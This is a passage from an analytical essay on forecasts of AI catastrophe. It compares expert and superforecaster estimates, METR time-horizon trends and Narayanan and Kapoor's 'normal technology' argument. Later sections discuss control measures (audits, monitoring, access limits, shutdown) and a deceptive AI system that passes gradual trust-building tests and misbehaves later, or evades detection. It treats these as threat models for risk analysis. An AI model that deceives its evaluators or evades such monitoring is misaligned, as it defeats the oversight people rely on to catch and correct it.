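The scenarios therefore differ mostly in whether AI arrives early or late. Person A relied on the stronger assumption that dangerous AI would not arrive this century. Neither median on the panel can depend much on that assumption, because a forecaster who gives "no AGI before 2100" only a 20% chance has a failure multiplier of at most 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25.

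### Conditional forecasts and causes

Conditional forecasts are enough to calculate a failure multiplier, but the eight-point difference between the scenarios does not show how much risk a deliberate slowdown would remove. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with people at the institute, illustrates the problem with an election. A forecaster may expect a weak economy if the opposition wins because a weak economy helps the opposition win. The forecast could be accurate even if the opposition's policies would do no harm.

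Rapid AI progress may also share causes with catastrophe. It is more likely when companies or states are racing each other and governments have imposed few rules, and both conditions could raise the risk at any speed. The bias might also go the other way. Progress could be slow because an AI disaster in 2028 frightened governments into stopping large training runs, and a forecaster who assumes slow progress has to include that possibility. Estimating the effect of a slowdown would require comparing worlds that were alike until somebody slowed AI development in one of them.

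### Why panelists expect speed to matter

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. That reason applies to all the routes to catastrophe they named, which Insider.gr lists as engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, AI-driven escalation of a nuclear conflict and AI that turns against humanity. By the panel's reasoning, then, slow progress would reduce the risk from every route but not eliminate it.

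The institute also asked separately about catastrophes from AI and from any cause, which the XPT follow-up did not do. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave 10% by 2100 for AI and 15% for any cause. The institute calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Dividing the 2% AI risk under slow progress by 30% gives a total risk of about 6.7%. That would leave about 5% for all other causes in either scenario, so nearly all the extra risk under rapid progress comes from AI.

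Panelists who gave AI a large share of the risk argued that it is becoming part of every path to catastrophe. Those who gave it a small share thought the other main dangers were substantial on their own. One optimist wrote that so many deaths would probably require human decisions, even if AI played a supporting role. Some of this disagreement is about when to blame AI. Two people who expect the same war may give different probabilities of an AI catastrophe because only one of them would blame the AI system that advised a general.

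They also disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. The median expert gave a 62% probability that by the end of 2050 AI will cause a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. The most commonly expected causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

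Such an event may come too late to serve as a warning. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that, if one ever occurs, it will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by the probability that one ever occurs gives only about a 16% chance of one by 2031 for experts and 18% for superforecasters, although the chance would presumably be higher with rapid progress.

Governments might act without waiting for a disaster. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The experts gave a 25% chance that this will happen by 2028. Those who expected it early pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Others thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace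 state action, or that governments would regulate how people use AI rather than its release.

On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count the order, because the models were already public. The order shows that a government can act quickly, but it is weaker evidence that governments will stop a dangerous system before its release.

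The speed of progress made less difference to more familiar harms. The median expert expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion, or 52% more, with rapid progress. The catastrophe figures also leave out some political harms. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance that two of eight large democracies, including the United States and India, will become authoritarian by 2040 at roughly 25%.

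### The pilot study on faster AI research

An earlier study separated the speed of progress from its consequences more directly. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran this pilot with the institute and published it in August 2025. The pilot included only 8 experts, chosen for their experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 superforecasters.

The forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. Specifically, they were asked whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute measures computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. For example, if a model is trained with twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

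The median expert gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. The participants then answered again while assuming various results from tests of AI systems. Assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, nearly closing the gap. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would have changed their forecasts little, because many already expected such scores by 2027. Assuming that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the expert participants thought acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

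Experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the effects of rapid AI progress when both were told to assume it. The pilot covered four extreme social outcomes, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. With no acceleration assumed, the experts' median was above 18% for every outcome and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%, at least a 36-fold difference. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' probabilities by similar proportions, so the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on that, and they expected physical and technical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

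These outcomes are imperfect stand-ins for catastrophe. An economic boom could double energy use, and COVID-19 killed far less than 10% of humanity. METR also warns that some of the medians are fragile, because participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

Some acceleration may already have happened. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR report of November 5, 2026, which concluded that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. The estimate covers only one company and uses a different measure from the pilot's, and Anthropic withheld the most important data as proprietary. One of its founders agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. The report is a reason to take the rapid scenario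 more seriously, but too little of its evidence is public to support a particular probability.

### What remains of the low estimates

Assuming rapid progress raises the LEAP experts' estimate from a few percent to 10%. The median superforecaster's estimate rises from 2.4% to about 5%, which is no longer very low for a catastrophe on this scale. If superforecasters still expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, as their XPT medians implied, a 5% risk of catastrophe would mean a 0.9% risk of extinction, close to the 1% they gave when they assumed AGI by 2070.

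The experts' estimate is about twice the superforecasters' whether or not the two groups assume rapid progress, so different expectations about the speed of progress before 2030 explain little of the gap. Superforecasters gave the smaller disaster a higher probability than the experts did, so doubt that AI will do serious harm doesn't explain the gap either. But their probability of that disaster by 2050 is 80 times their probability of a catastrophe, compared with 31 times for the experts. Like the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises, these superforecasters mostly expect people to contain the damage.

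Medians do not show how many individuals resemble person A. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the experts' early forecasts to disagreement between experts, and some panelists may have multipliers far above 2. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more basic objection in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that such probabilities are not based on any validated model, although Narayanan advises LEAP and values its work. Their objection applies especially to the 10%, which is a forecast for a world unlike any that forecasters have experienced.

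The rapid scenario also rules out only one possible reason for a low estimate. A panelist can accept that AI will match the best humans by 2030 and still expect businesses, armies and governments to take decades to put it to use. Even when assuming rapid progress, only the AI industry specialists in the study that Klement summarizes expected economic growth above 4% a year, which suggests that most of the other forecasters assumed slow adoption or something similar.

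## Whether skeptical forecasters updated when AI progress beat their forecasts

The XPT participants gave their last forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI then improved faster than most of them had expected. If their low estimates of extinction risk depended on slow progress, this faster progress should have raised those estimates, and their own answers allow a rough calculation of how much.

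### How the XPT forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had known answers. They included questions about AI performance on four tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results.

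| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were surprised, but the experts had given each result two to four times the probability that superforecasters gave it. An observer who gave even odds in 2022 on which group understood AI progress better would now have reason to favor the experts. The odds are probably much closer to the two-to-four range for a single result than to the 65 to 1 that four independent results would give, because the same improvement in large language models lies behind all four. However, adopting the experts' timelines to AGI would have raised the superforecasters' extinction estimate only to 0.33%.

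Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters had expected less change than the experts in both AI and green technology, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on hydrogen and carbon removal.

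Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not beat trend extrapolation. Anyone who expects an AI trend to change therefore needs a specific reason, because the participants' general judgment was no more accurate here than extending the trend.

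The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about any long-term existential risk it checked. A superforecaster's error about the Olympiad, or an expert's better forecast, is therefore weak evidence about whether that person's estimate of extinction risk is right. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%.

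### Later benchmark forecasts

Forecasters kept underestimating AI after the tournament. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The jump was smaller than it looks, because GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems and, as a reader pointed out, earlier models had between them already solved three.

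People who expected rapid progress forecast some benchmark scores more accurately. Epoch AI analyzed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test (88% against 80.9%), and underestimated it on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). They also expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

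A one-year forecast is easier than the XPT's three-year forecasts, so this comparison does not prove that concerned forecasters are more skilled. Among the 421, those who expected human-level machines after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them sooner. Epoch AI explains that someone can predict high benchmark scores and still have long timelines if they think the scores are a poor guide to how close AI is to replacing workers. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagrees with forecasters with short timelines largely on this point.

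### Changes of view on the LEAP panel

LEAP offers better evidence of updating, because the institute can ask the same people a question again. In summer 2025 it asked panelists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level Technological Richter Scale. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. It repeated the question in the panel's eighth survey, from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

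Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters ended slightly above where the experts had started, and the gap between the groups halved. Their most common choice for the most likely level rose from 7, a "technology of the decade", in 2025 to 8, a "technology of the century", in 2026. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that.

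In the same survey, both groups gave an 80% probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Under the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 75% chance that it would happen by 2065. The superforecasters' unconditional probability that it happens by 2047 is 40% (0.8 × 50%), so it would be false to say they gave a 50% chance without stating the condition.

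The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much as human labor. This definition is easier to meet than the 2022 survey's because it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost.

A change in the median date may not reflect new evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 to 2047 with a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, and leaves open whether the researchers were learning or following the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. LEAP's dates, 21 and 24 years ahead, also fit that habit. But the superforecasters' dates have moved earlier. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts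 tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that in 2022 their median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, 38 years ahead, even though the definition was less demanding and required a system to pass a two-hour Turing test and three narrower tests.

### The current pace of progress

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on its earlier set of tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, or a doubling every 3.6 months instead of every 7.6. A fair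 summary of these estimates is a doubling time of roughly four months.

Some of the acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed its task set, its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that limit. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, accounts for a large share of spending on computing power.

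LEAP's forecasters seem to have already expected a slowdown. When the eighth survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. That implies a doubling roughly every seven months, close to the pace before 2024. Doubling every four months would give about 6.4 hours. On May 8, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which covered most of the growth predicted for the year.

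Superforecasters, however, expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Specialists who extrapolate trends have also underestimated the pace of progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns tasks that a model must complete without writing out its reasoning. Its researchers had predicted, using data up to April 2026, that time horizons on such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably reached between 15 and 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough because the model came close to exhausting the tests.

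### What a consistent update would be

In the 2022 figures, the superforecasters' 0.225% risk of extinction was the product of a 22.5% implied probability of AGI by 2070 and a 1% risk of extinction if it arrived. The LEAP superforecasters' answers give a 40% probability of AGI by 2047, which implies at least 40% by 2070. If the conditional risk stays at 1%, the estimate should rise to at least 0.4%.

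The 40% is a minimum. If the superforecasters' dates are spread out like the experts', their probability of AGI by 2070 is about 60%. The result also depends on the 2022 baseline, which is uncertain. The superforecasters' direct answer for 2070 was 13%, but in the tournament they had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. Hadshar says their views appear inconsistent, since about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least even odds, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years.

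| Measure of AGI timelines | Probability in 2022 | Probability in 2026 | Extinction estimate in 2022 | Consistent estimate in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070, implied | 22.5% | 40% | 0.225% | 0.40% |
| AGI by 2070, implied, with the experts' spread of dates | 22.5% | 60% | 0.225% | 0.60% |
| AGI by 2070, stated directly | 13% | 40% | 0.225% | 0.47% |
| AGI by 2100, affirmed by Bostrom or by most panelists | 75% | 80% | 0.38% | 0.41% |

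The third row includes the 0.11% risk that the 2022 answers imply if AGI does not arrive by 2070. The last row compares the two most similar questions, since both concern whether people will agree that AGI exists. By that measure, superforecasters have hardly changed their minds about whether AGI will come this century, but their probability of AGI by about 2050 has doubled.

Earlier arrival of AGI should in itself raise the risk, because it leaves more years before 2100 in which a catastrophe could happen. If the superforecasters were imagining AGI in about 2060, their conditional risks of 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200 both correspond to between 0.02% and 0.025% a year. Moving AGI to 2045 adds 15 years and raises the conditional risk by 2100 from 1% to about 1.4%. The first two estimates in the table then become 0.55% and 0.83%. The higher one is nearly four times the original 0.225%, but still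 below 1%.

This calculation combines answers from different panels, multiplies medians, and treats two definitions of AGI as one. Because LEAP's definition is easier to meet, the probability of AGI in the 2022 sense could be below 40%. The calculation still shows roughly how large a change to expect. Each additional ten percentage points of probability for AGI by 2070 should add only 0.1 points to the superforecasters' estimate. For the XPT's AI experts, whose conditional risk was 6%, the same change should add 0.6 points. Fast progress should therefore widen the gap between the groups in percentage points even if both update perfectly, and a superforecaster who moves by a fraction of a point may have updated correctly.

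### Whether the risk estimates moved

None of these panels has answered the same question about AI risk twice since 2022. The XPT participants revised their forecasts during the tournament, but it ended before AI progress started beating those forecasts. In the closest comparison available, the XPT superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, and LEAP's superforecasters gave 2.4% in its ninth survey. The definitions of catastrophe are nearly the same, but the panels differ.

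Whether that rise is too small depends on which AGI forecast it is compared with. If superforecasters' probability of AGI by 2070 went from 22.5% to 40% and nothing else changed, their 2.13% estimate of catastrophe should have risen to about 3.8%. If the relevant change is in their probability of AGI by 2100, from 75% to 80%, the estimate should have risen to about 2.3%. That is almost exactly what happened, though AGI arriving earlier would justify a somewhat larger rise.

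Superforecasters seem to have taken at least some of the evidence into account. They moved about twice as far as the experts on the Technological Richter Scale, and they now expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do. But they may have revised their forecasts of AI without updating their forecasts of risk to match. People who can give AGI a higher probability under one wording than under another could easily give inconsistent answers to two related questions.

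Skeptical forecasters may instead have lowered their estimate of the risk once powerful AI exists, which would offset part of the effect of shorter timelines. In the eighth LEAP survey, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. So many superforecasters expect AI to be both powerful and beneficial, but nobody knows what they would have said in 2022.

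A similar pattern appears in their forecasts about their own work. LEAP superforecasters expected AI to beat a superforecaster benchmark called ForecastBench by 2028, two years before the experts' date. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) points out that many of those who predicted an early date also argued that it would mean little, because the human baseline dates from 2024, many questions concern weather, sports or financial data, and one of the many AI systems entering may pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the objections are sensible. The danger is that a forecaster who concludes after each milestone that it mattered less than expected can accept any amount of AI progress without ever raising an estimate of risk.

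For the median superforecaster, the best-supported explanation is that the low estimate never depended much on AGI failing to arrive, since the group's median forecast already gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2100. This explanation makes the estimate coherent but doesn't show that it is correct, because the estimate then depends on catastrophe being unlikely even if AGI arrives, which no benchmark result has tested.

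It also cannot be true of everyone. If the superforecaster who gave Carlsmith's systems only a 5% chance of being feasible by 2070 now accepts 40%, that person's 0.1% estimate should rise eightfold, to 0.8%. Another superforecaster gave the systems a 90% chance and still reached 0.1%, so that estimate should barely change. Asking both of them again would be the informative test.

Named forecasters who have publicly changed their minds have mostly revised their dates, in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, pushed back their expected dates for AGI during 2025 and moved them earlier again in 2026. Peter Wildeford, a highly ranked forecaster, also pushed his back in 2025. None of the three is an AI skeptic. Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize with Erdil, did not join the general move toward earlier dates in 2023 and 2024. Erdil doubts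 that benchmark scores measure progress toward replacing workers, so for him evidence of how businesses use AI would be a better reason to update than another record score.

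## Slow diffusion in the case for AI as a normal technology

Like Erdil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distrust benchmark scores. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI could do very well on benchmarks and still take decades to transform the economy. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so a "normal technology" in their sense can be a major one.

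The essay's economic argument depends mostly on AI spreading slowly. Its argument about catastrophe also depends on slow diffusion, which would give people time to make AI safe, but it depends as well on defenses outside AI systems and on doubt that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a coherent threat. The consequences of fast diffusion therefore differ from one danger to another.

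### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new kinds of organization, social norms and laws.

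*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) illustrates these stages with software engineering. Coding agents made language models useful to programmers, who then had to learn how to produce reliable software with the agents. In the last stage, companies might stop buying software made for millions of users and have AI write their own. Narayanan expects that stage to take decades and says it has hardly begun, even in software.

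Different factors slow each stage. The cost of computing power slows invention, as does researchers' tendency to concentrate on popular ideas, which led them to neglect neural networks for decades. Innovation is slow when developers have to learn from the real world. The program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by learning from their own driving, but this took more than twenty years because developers could not safely put large numbers of immature cars on the road.

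Adoption depends on people changing their habits. A survey the essay cites found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Diffusion takes longest, as the history of electricity shows. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric power until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

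Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they expect benefits and harms to come mainly from deployment. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. The benchmark results that surprised the XPT superforecasters are therefore little evidence against their argument.

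### Why the riskiest uses should come last

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. One reason for the slow spread is that complex models are hard to test. Regulators add to the delay, for example when the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices.

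The Knight First Amendment Institute essay illustrates the danger with a sepsis-detection tool made by Epic, a medical software company. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

This example supports only part of the claim. It shows why hospitals should be careful, but many had adopted the tool before outside researchers measured how badly it performed. Even if diffusion is slow on average, a faulty system can still be adopted. That matters little if each failure is small and correctable, but a great deal if a single failure could be catastrophic.

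### Why people would stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world. People who fear superintelligence usually assume that a capable enough system will gain power whatever anyone does, so they focus on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but want to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

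"AI as Normal Technology" also questions the comparison behind the word "superintelligence." It argues that because people can use AI too, AI acting alone should be compared with people working with AI. It predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Control, as Narayanan and Kapoor use the term, includes several methods. Auditors can test a system before anyone relies on it, and monitoring software can alert staff when it behaves unusually. Engineers can limit its access to what its task requires and make it shut down safely if something goes wrong. A person does not have to approve every action, which would remove most of the benefit of automation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want such controls because a poorly controlled system makes too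 many costly mistakes. They also expect supervising AI to take up a growing share of human work.

### Which premise blocks which risk

To limit accidents, "AI as Normal Technology" relies mainly on companies' incentives, and on safety regulation where those incentives are too weak. Slow diffusion helps by exposing faults while few people depend on a system. The paper acknowledges an exception for a company so large that its failure would harm everyone. For instance, if one AI agent controlled nearly every consumer device, its misbehavior could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. The paper proposes to prevent this by stopping any company from becoming so dominant.

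The answer to arms races between companies in "AI as Normal Technology" depends more on slow diffusion. In a race, careless companies can drive out careful ones. This happened in meatpacking, mining and aviation until regulators made companies bear the cost of poor safety. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks. Social media is the paper's counterexample, because its harms are hard to trace to a product and regulators acted slowly. The paper acknowledges that AI might spread too quickly for regulators to intervene in time, although it had found no sign of this in consequential uses.

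Governments have little to gain from racing each other with lax rules on civilian AI, because an accident mostly hurts the country that allowed it. The essay compares this with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. This reasoning does not apply to military AI, which the essay leaves out, so it does not rule out AI leading to war.

Slow diffusion gives almost no protection against misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that it does. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational adoption. They rely instead on defenses outside the model. A model writing a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, but spam filters and secure browsers can still protect the recipient. For biological weapons,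 the defenses are controls on dangerous materials and equipment. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.

Slow diffusion could even make misuse worse if attackers adopt AI quickly and defenders slowly, because the obstacles that delay economic growth would also delay protection. A criminal group can start using a new model the day it appears, while a hospital may need years to approve and install the tools that would protect it. According to the guide, air traffic control still depends on technology from the mid-20th century.

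The argument against catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user, depends on several premises all being true. One is that organizations trust a system with important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory.

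A deceptive system could pass these tests and misbehave later. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. They expect the defenses against misuse to limit the damage if detection fails. But a system that could easily outwit its supervisors might evade detection and overcome those defenses, so this part of the argument depends on their doubt about superintelligence.

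*AI as Normal Technology* also calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. This is a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't justify a lower estimate in the meantime, because 2% was the right figure for the evidence astronomers then had. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, objects to setting such risks aside. It was written by Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*.

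### Resilience, and the absence of a number

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on many defenses outside the AI model itself, so they prefer resilience to drastic limits on who may build powerful AI. Resilience means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. The limits might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, they would leave the market to a few companies and make many products depend on the same models. One flaw could then affect all those products, which in reactor safety is called a common-cause failure.

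"AI as Normal Technology" gives no probability of catastrophe and describes its forecast as the median outcome, which leaves open how bad the less likely outcomes are. Someone could agree that AI will most likely behave like electricity and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Anyone who cites the essay to support an estimate far below 1% needs further reasons to think the alternatives are that unlikely.

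### What would survive fast diffusion

| Risk | Main protection in the essay | Effect of fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Companies' incentives and safety rules | Weaker, because many people may rely on a system before its faults appear |
| Arms races between companies | Regulation of each industry | Much weaker, because rules may arrive too late |
| Misuse | Defenses outside the model | Little direct effect, and possibly better protection if defenders adopt AI faster |
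| Misalignment | Gradual trust, outside defenses and limits to AI's advantage over people | Weaker, because organizations may skip the gradual testing |

The safety argument could survive even if the assumption of slow diffusion turned out to be wrong. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that the economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a reader can consistently accept one without the other. If AI spread through the economy in five years, the prediction of gradual economic change would be wrong. People might still be able to control AI without first solving alignment, as the safety argument claims, but they would have less time to build the controls.

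The two arguments do share a broader premise, that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so no system can remove them by improving its own design. These limits include customers' habits, laws, physical experiments and security systems. This premise comes closer to being a common-mode defeater. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to recognize this when they write that, if they are mistaken, it is "more likely that we will be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong."

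### Whether AI is spreading quickly

Figures on business use mostly fit the slow-diffusion account. According to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026), the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to July 2026, based on the same Census question. At that pace, half of all firms would be using AI by early 2031, and a firm can count as a user without relying on AI for much.

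Large companies are adopting AI faster, but with little visible effect on profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

In software, most of AI's productivity gain is lost between writing code and having people use it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. A four-stage model would predict roughly this pattern, although new products may just need more time to find users.

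Consumer use is the best evidence against slow diffusion. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but had apparently only doubled that number a year later. It now has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so the slowdown did not last. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that access is different from use. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day.

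However, OpenAI's later release of GPT-5 suggests that some barriers can fall quickly. ChatGPT began choosing a thinking model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything. A better product can remove an obstacle for hundreds of millions of people at once, but it can't change medical liability law, so the strongest evidence for slow diffusion is still in regulated work. In an American Medical Association survey, only 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

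Economists also seem to expect slow diffusion. Those in the 2026 study that Klement summarizes forecast growth of no more than 4% a year even if AI capabilities advance rapidly. At that rate, an economy takes about 18 years to double in size.

Such forecasts provide little evidence about catastrophe. They are compatible with the 10% risk that LEAP's experts gave for rapid progress, because an engineered pandemic or an AI system escaping control could happen without first raising economic growth.

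Today's adoption figures also can't settle the argument with people who expect faster change. In a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors say that both sides expect AI to spread gradually until "strong AGI" arrives. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. Either side would therefore have predicted a figure of 22% in 2026.

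### AI that does not wait for the economy

The most serious objection is that AI companies can use a new model for their own AI research as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for customers to change their habits or for regulators to approve a product. If this research produced much more capable systems, slow diffusion elsewhere would not have delayed them.

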